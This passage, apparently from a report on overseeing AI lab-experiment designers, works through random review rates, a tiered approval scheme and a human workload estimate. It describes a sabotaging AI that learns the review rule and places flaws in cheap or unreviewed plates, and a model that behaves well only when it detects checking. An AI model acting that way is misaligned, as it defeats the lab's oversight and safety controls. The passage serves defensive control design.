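The formula uses a fixed p, but a designer that intends sabotage can choose where to act once it learns the review rule. If the laboratory reviews only plates worth more than $5,000, the designer can put its flaws in cheaper ones. The past error rate in cheap plates would then be a poor predictor of the future rate.

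Random checks help here, as they do in choosing which results to repeat. Suppose the laboratory reviews 5% of routine plates, chosen at random, and each review has a 50% chance of detecting sabotage. A designer that corrupts 20 plates has about a 40% chance of being caught at least once, but one that corrupts a single plate has only a 2.5% chance. Random checks therefore cannot replace reviewing every step where one act could do great harm.

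### A tiered scheme

The controls described so far can be combined so that most experiments pass quickly and the few dangerous ones receive the most attention. The following scheme is a suggestion, and its delays are estimates, except for the committee times.

| Risk level | Example | Checks | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, within approved limits | Another plate of permitted ingredients | Software rules, fingerprint check, logging; random reviews | Seconds; longer if drawn for review |
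| Changed, but low hazard | Moving the controls; a new reagent batch | AI reviewer; a person decides if it flags a problem | Minutes; hours if flagged |
| New or costly | A new round, a new material or a higher limit | AI reviewer and one approver | Hours to a day |
| Serious, and impossible to stop or undo in time | The first five-litre batch | Review of the whole plan, two independent approvers and an interlock | One to several days, plus weeks if a committee must approve |

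Checks on a finding follow a separate scale from safety checks, because a harmless experiment can still produce an important false result. Routine results need only the planned analysis and hidden controls. Results chosen for an independent check also go to another laboratory, which may take weeks. The campaign can usually continue in the meantime, except for hazardous work that depends on the result.

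For the Ginkgo campaign, the human workload might look like this:

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each round | 6 × 4 hours | 24 |
| Approving new ingredients | 20 × 30 minutes | 10 |
| Reviewing a random 5% of plates | 24 × 20 minutes | 8 |
| Settling AI reviewers' flags | 48 × 10 minutes | 8 |
| Total | | 50 |

This is less than a third of the time needed to review every plate. The estimate depends most on the number of flags. It assumes that the AI reviewer flags 10% of plates. If the reviewer flagged half of them, settling the flags would take 40 hours instead of 8.

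The scheme still depends on classifying each experiment correctly, so whoever reviews the random sample should also check whether the software assigned each plate to the right level.

### Relaxing the checks over time

Laboratories will want to drop checks that rarely find anything, which is often sensible when the checks are for honest mistakes. Three hundred clean plates suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of similar plates are flawed. Under the rule in the previous section, reviewing them may then not be worthwhile. This record applies only to similar work, so laboratories should resume the checks after a new model, a new kind of experiment or a major change to the equipment, and continue them until they have a new record.

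As with sign-off, the objection is that a model may behave well only because somebody is checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its capabilities or misalignment. It also warns that as developers use AI to oversee other AI, people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Replacing a human approver with an AI reviewer after a run of good results could create the same problem in a laboratory.

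A laboratory can test for this by openly relaxing the checks and then secretly examining a random sample of the unreviewed runs. If flaws are more common there than in the reviewed runs, the laboratory should restore the checks. But if 1% of reviewed runs and 3% of unreviewed runs were flawed, it would need nearly 800 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would probably miss a model that misbehaved only at one valuable opportunity, and a model that treated secret checks as likely might behave well in the unreviewed runs too.

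The possible savings are also modest once a tiered scheme is in place. In the Ginkgo estimate, the model's good record could justify cutting some of the 16 hours of random reviews and flags. The other 34 hours are spent on new rounds and new ingredients, where past behaviour is a poorer guide. The 8 hours of random reviews should be among the last to be cut, because without them the laboratory would have little chance of noticing a change in the model's behaviour.
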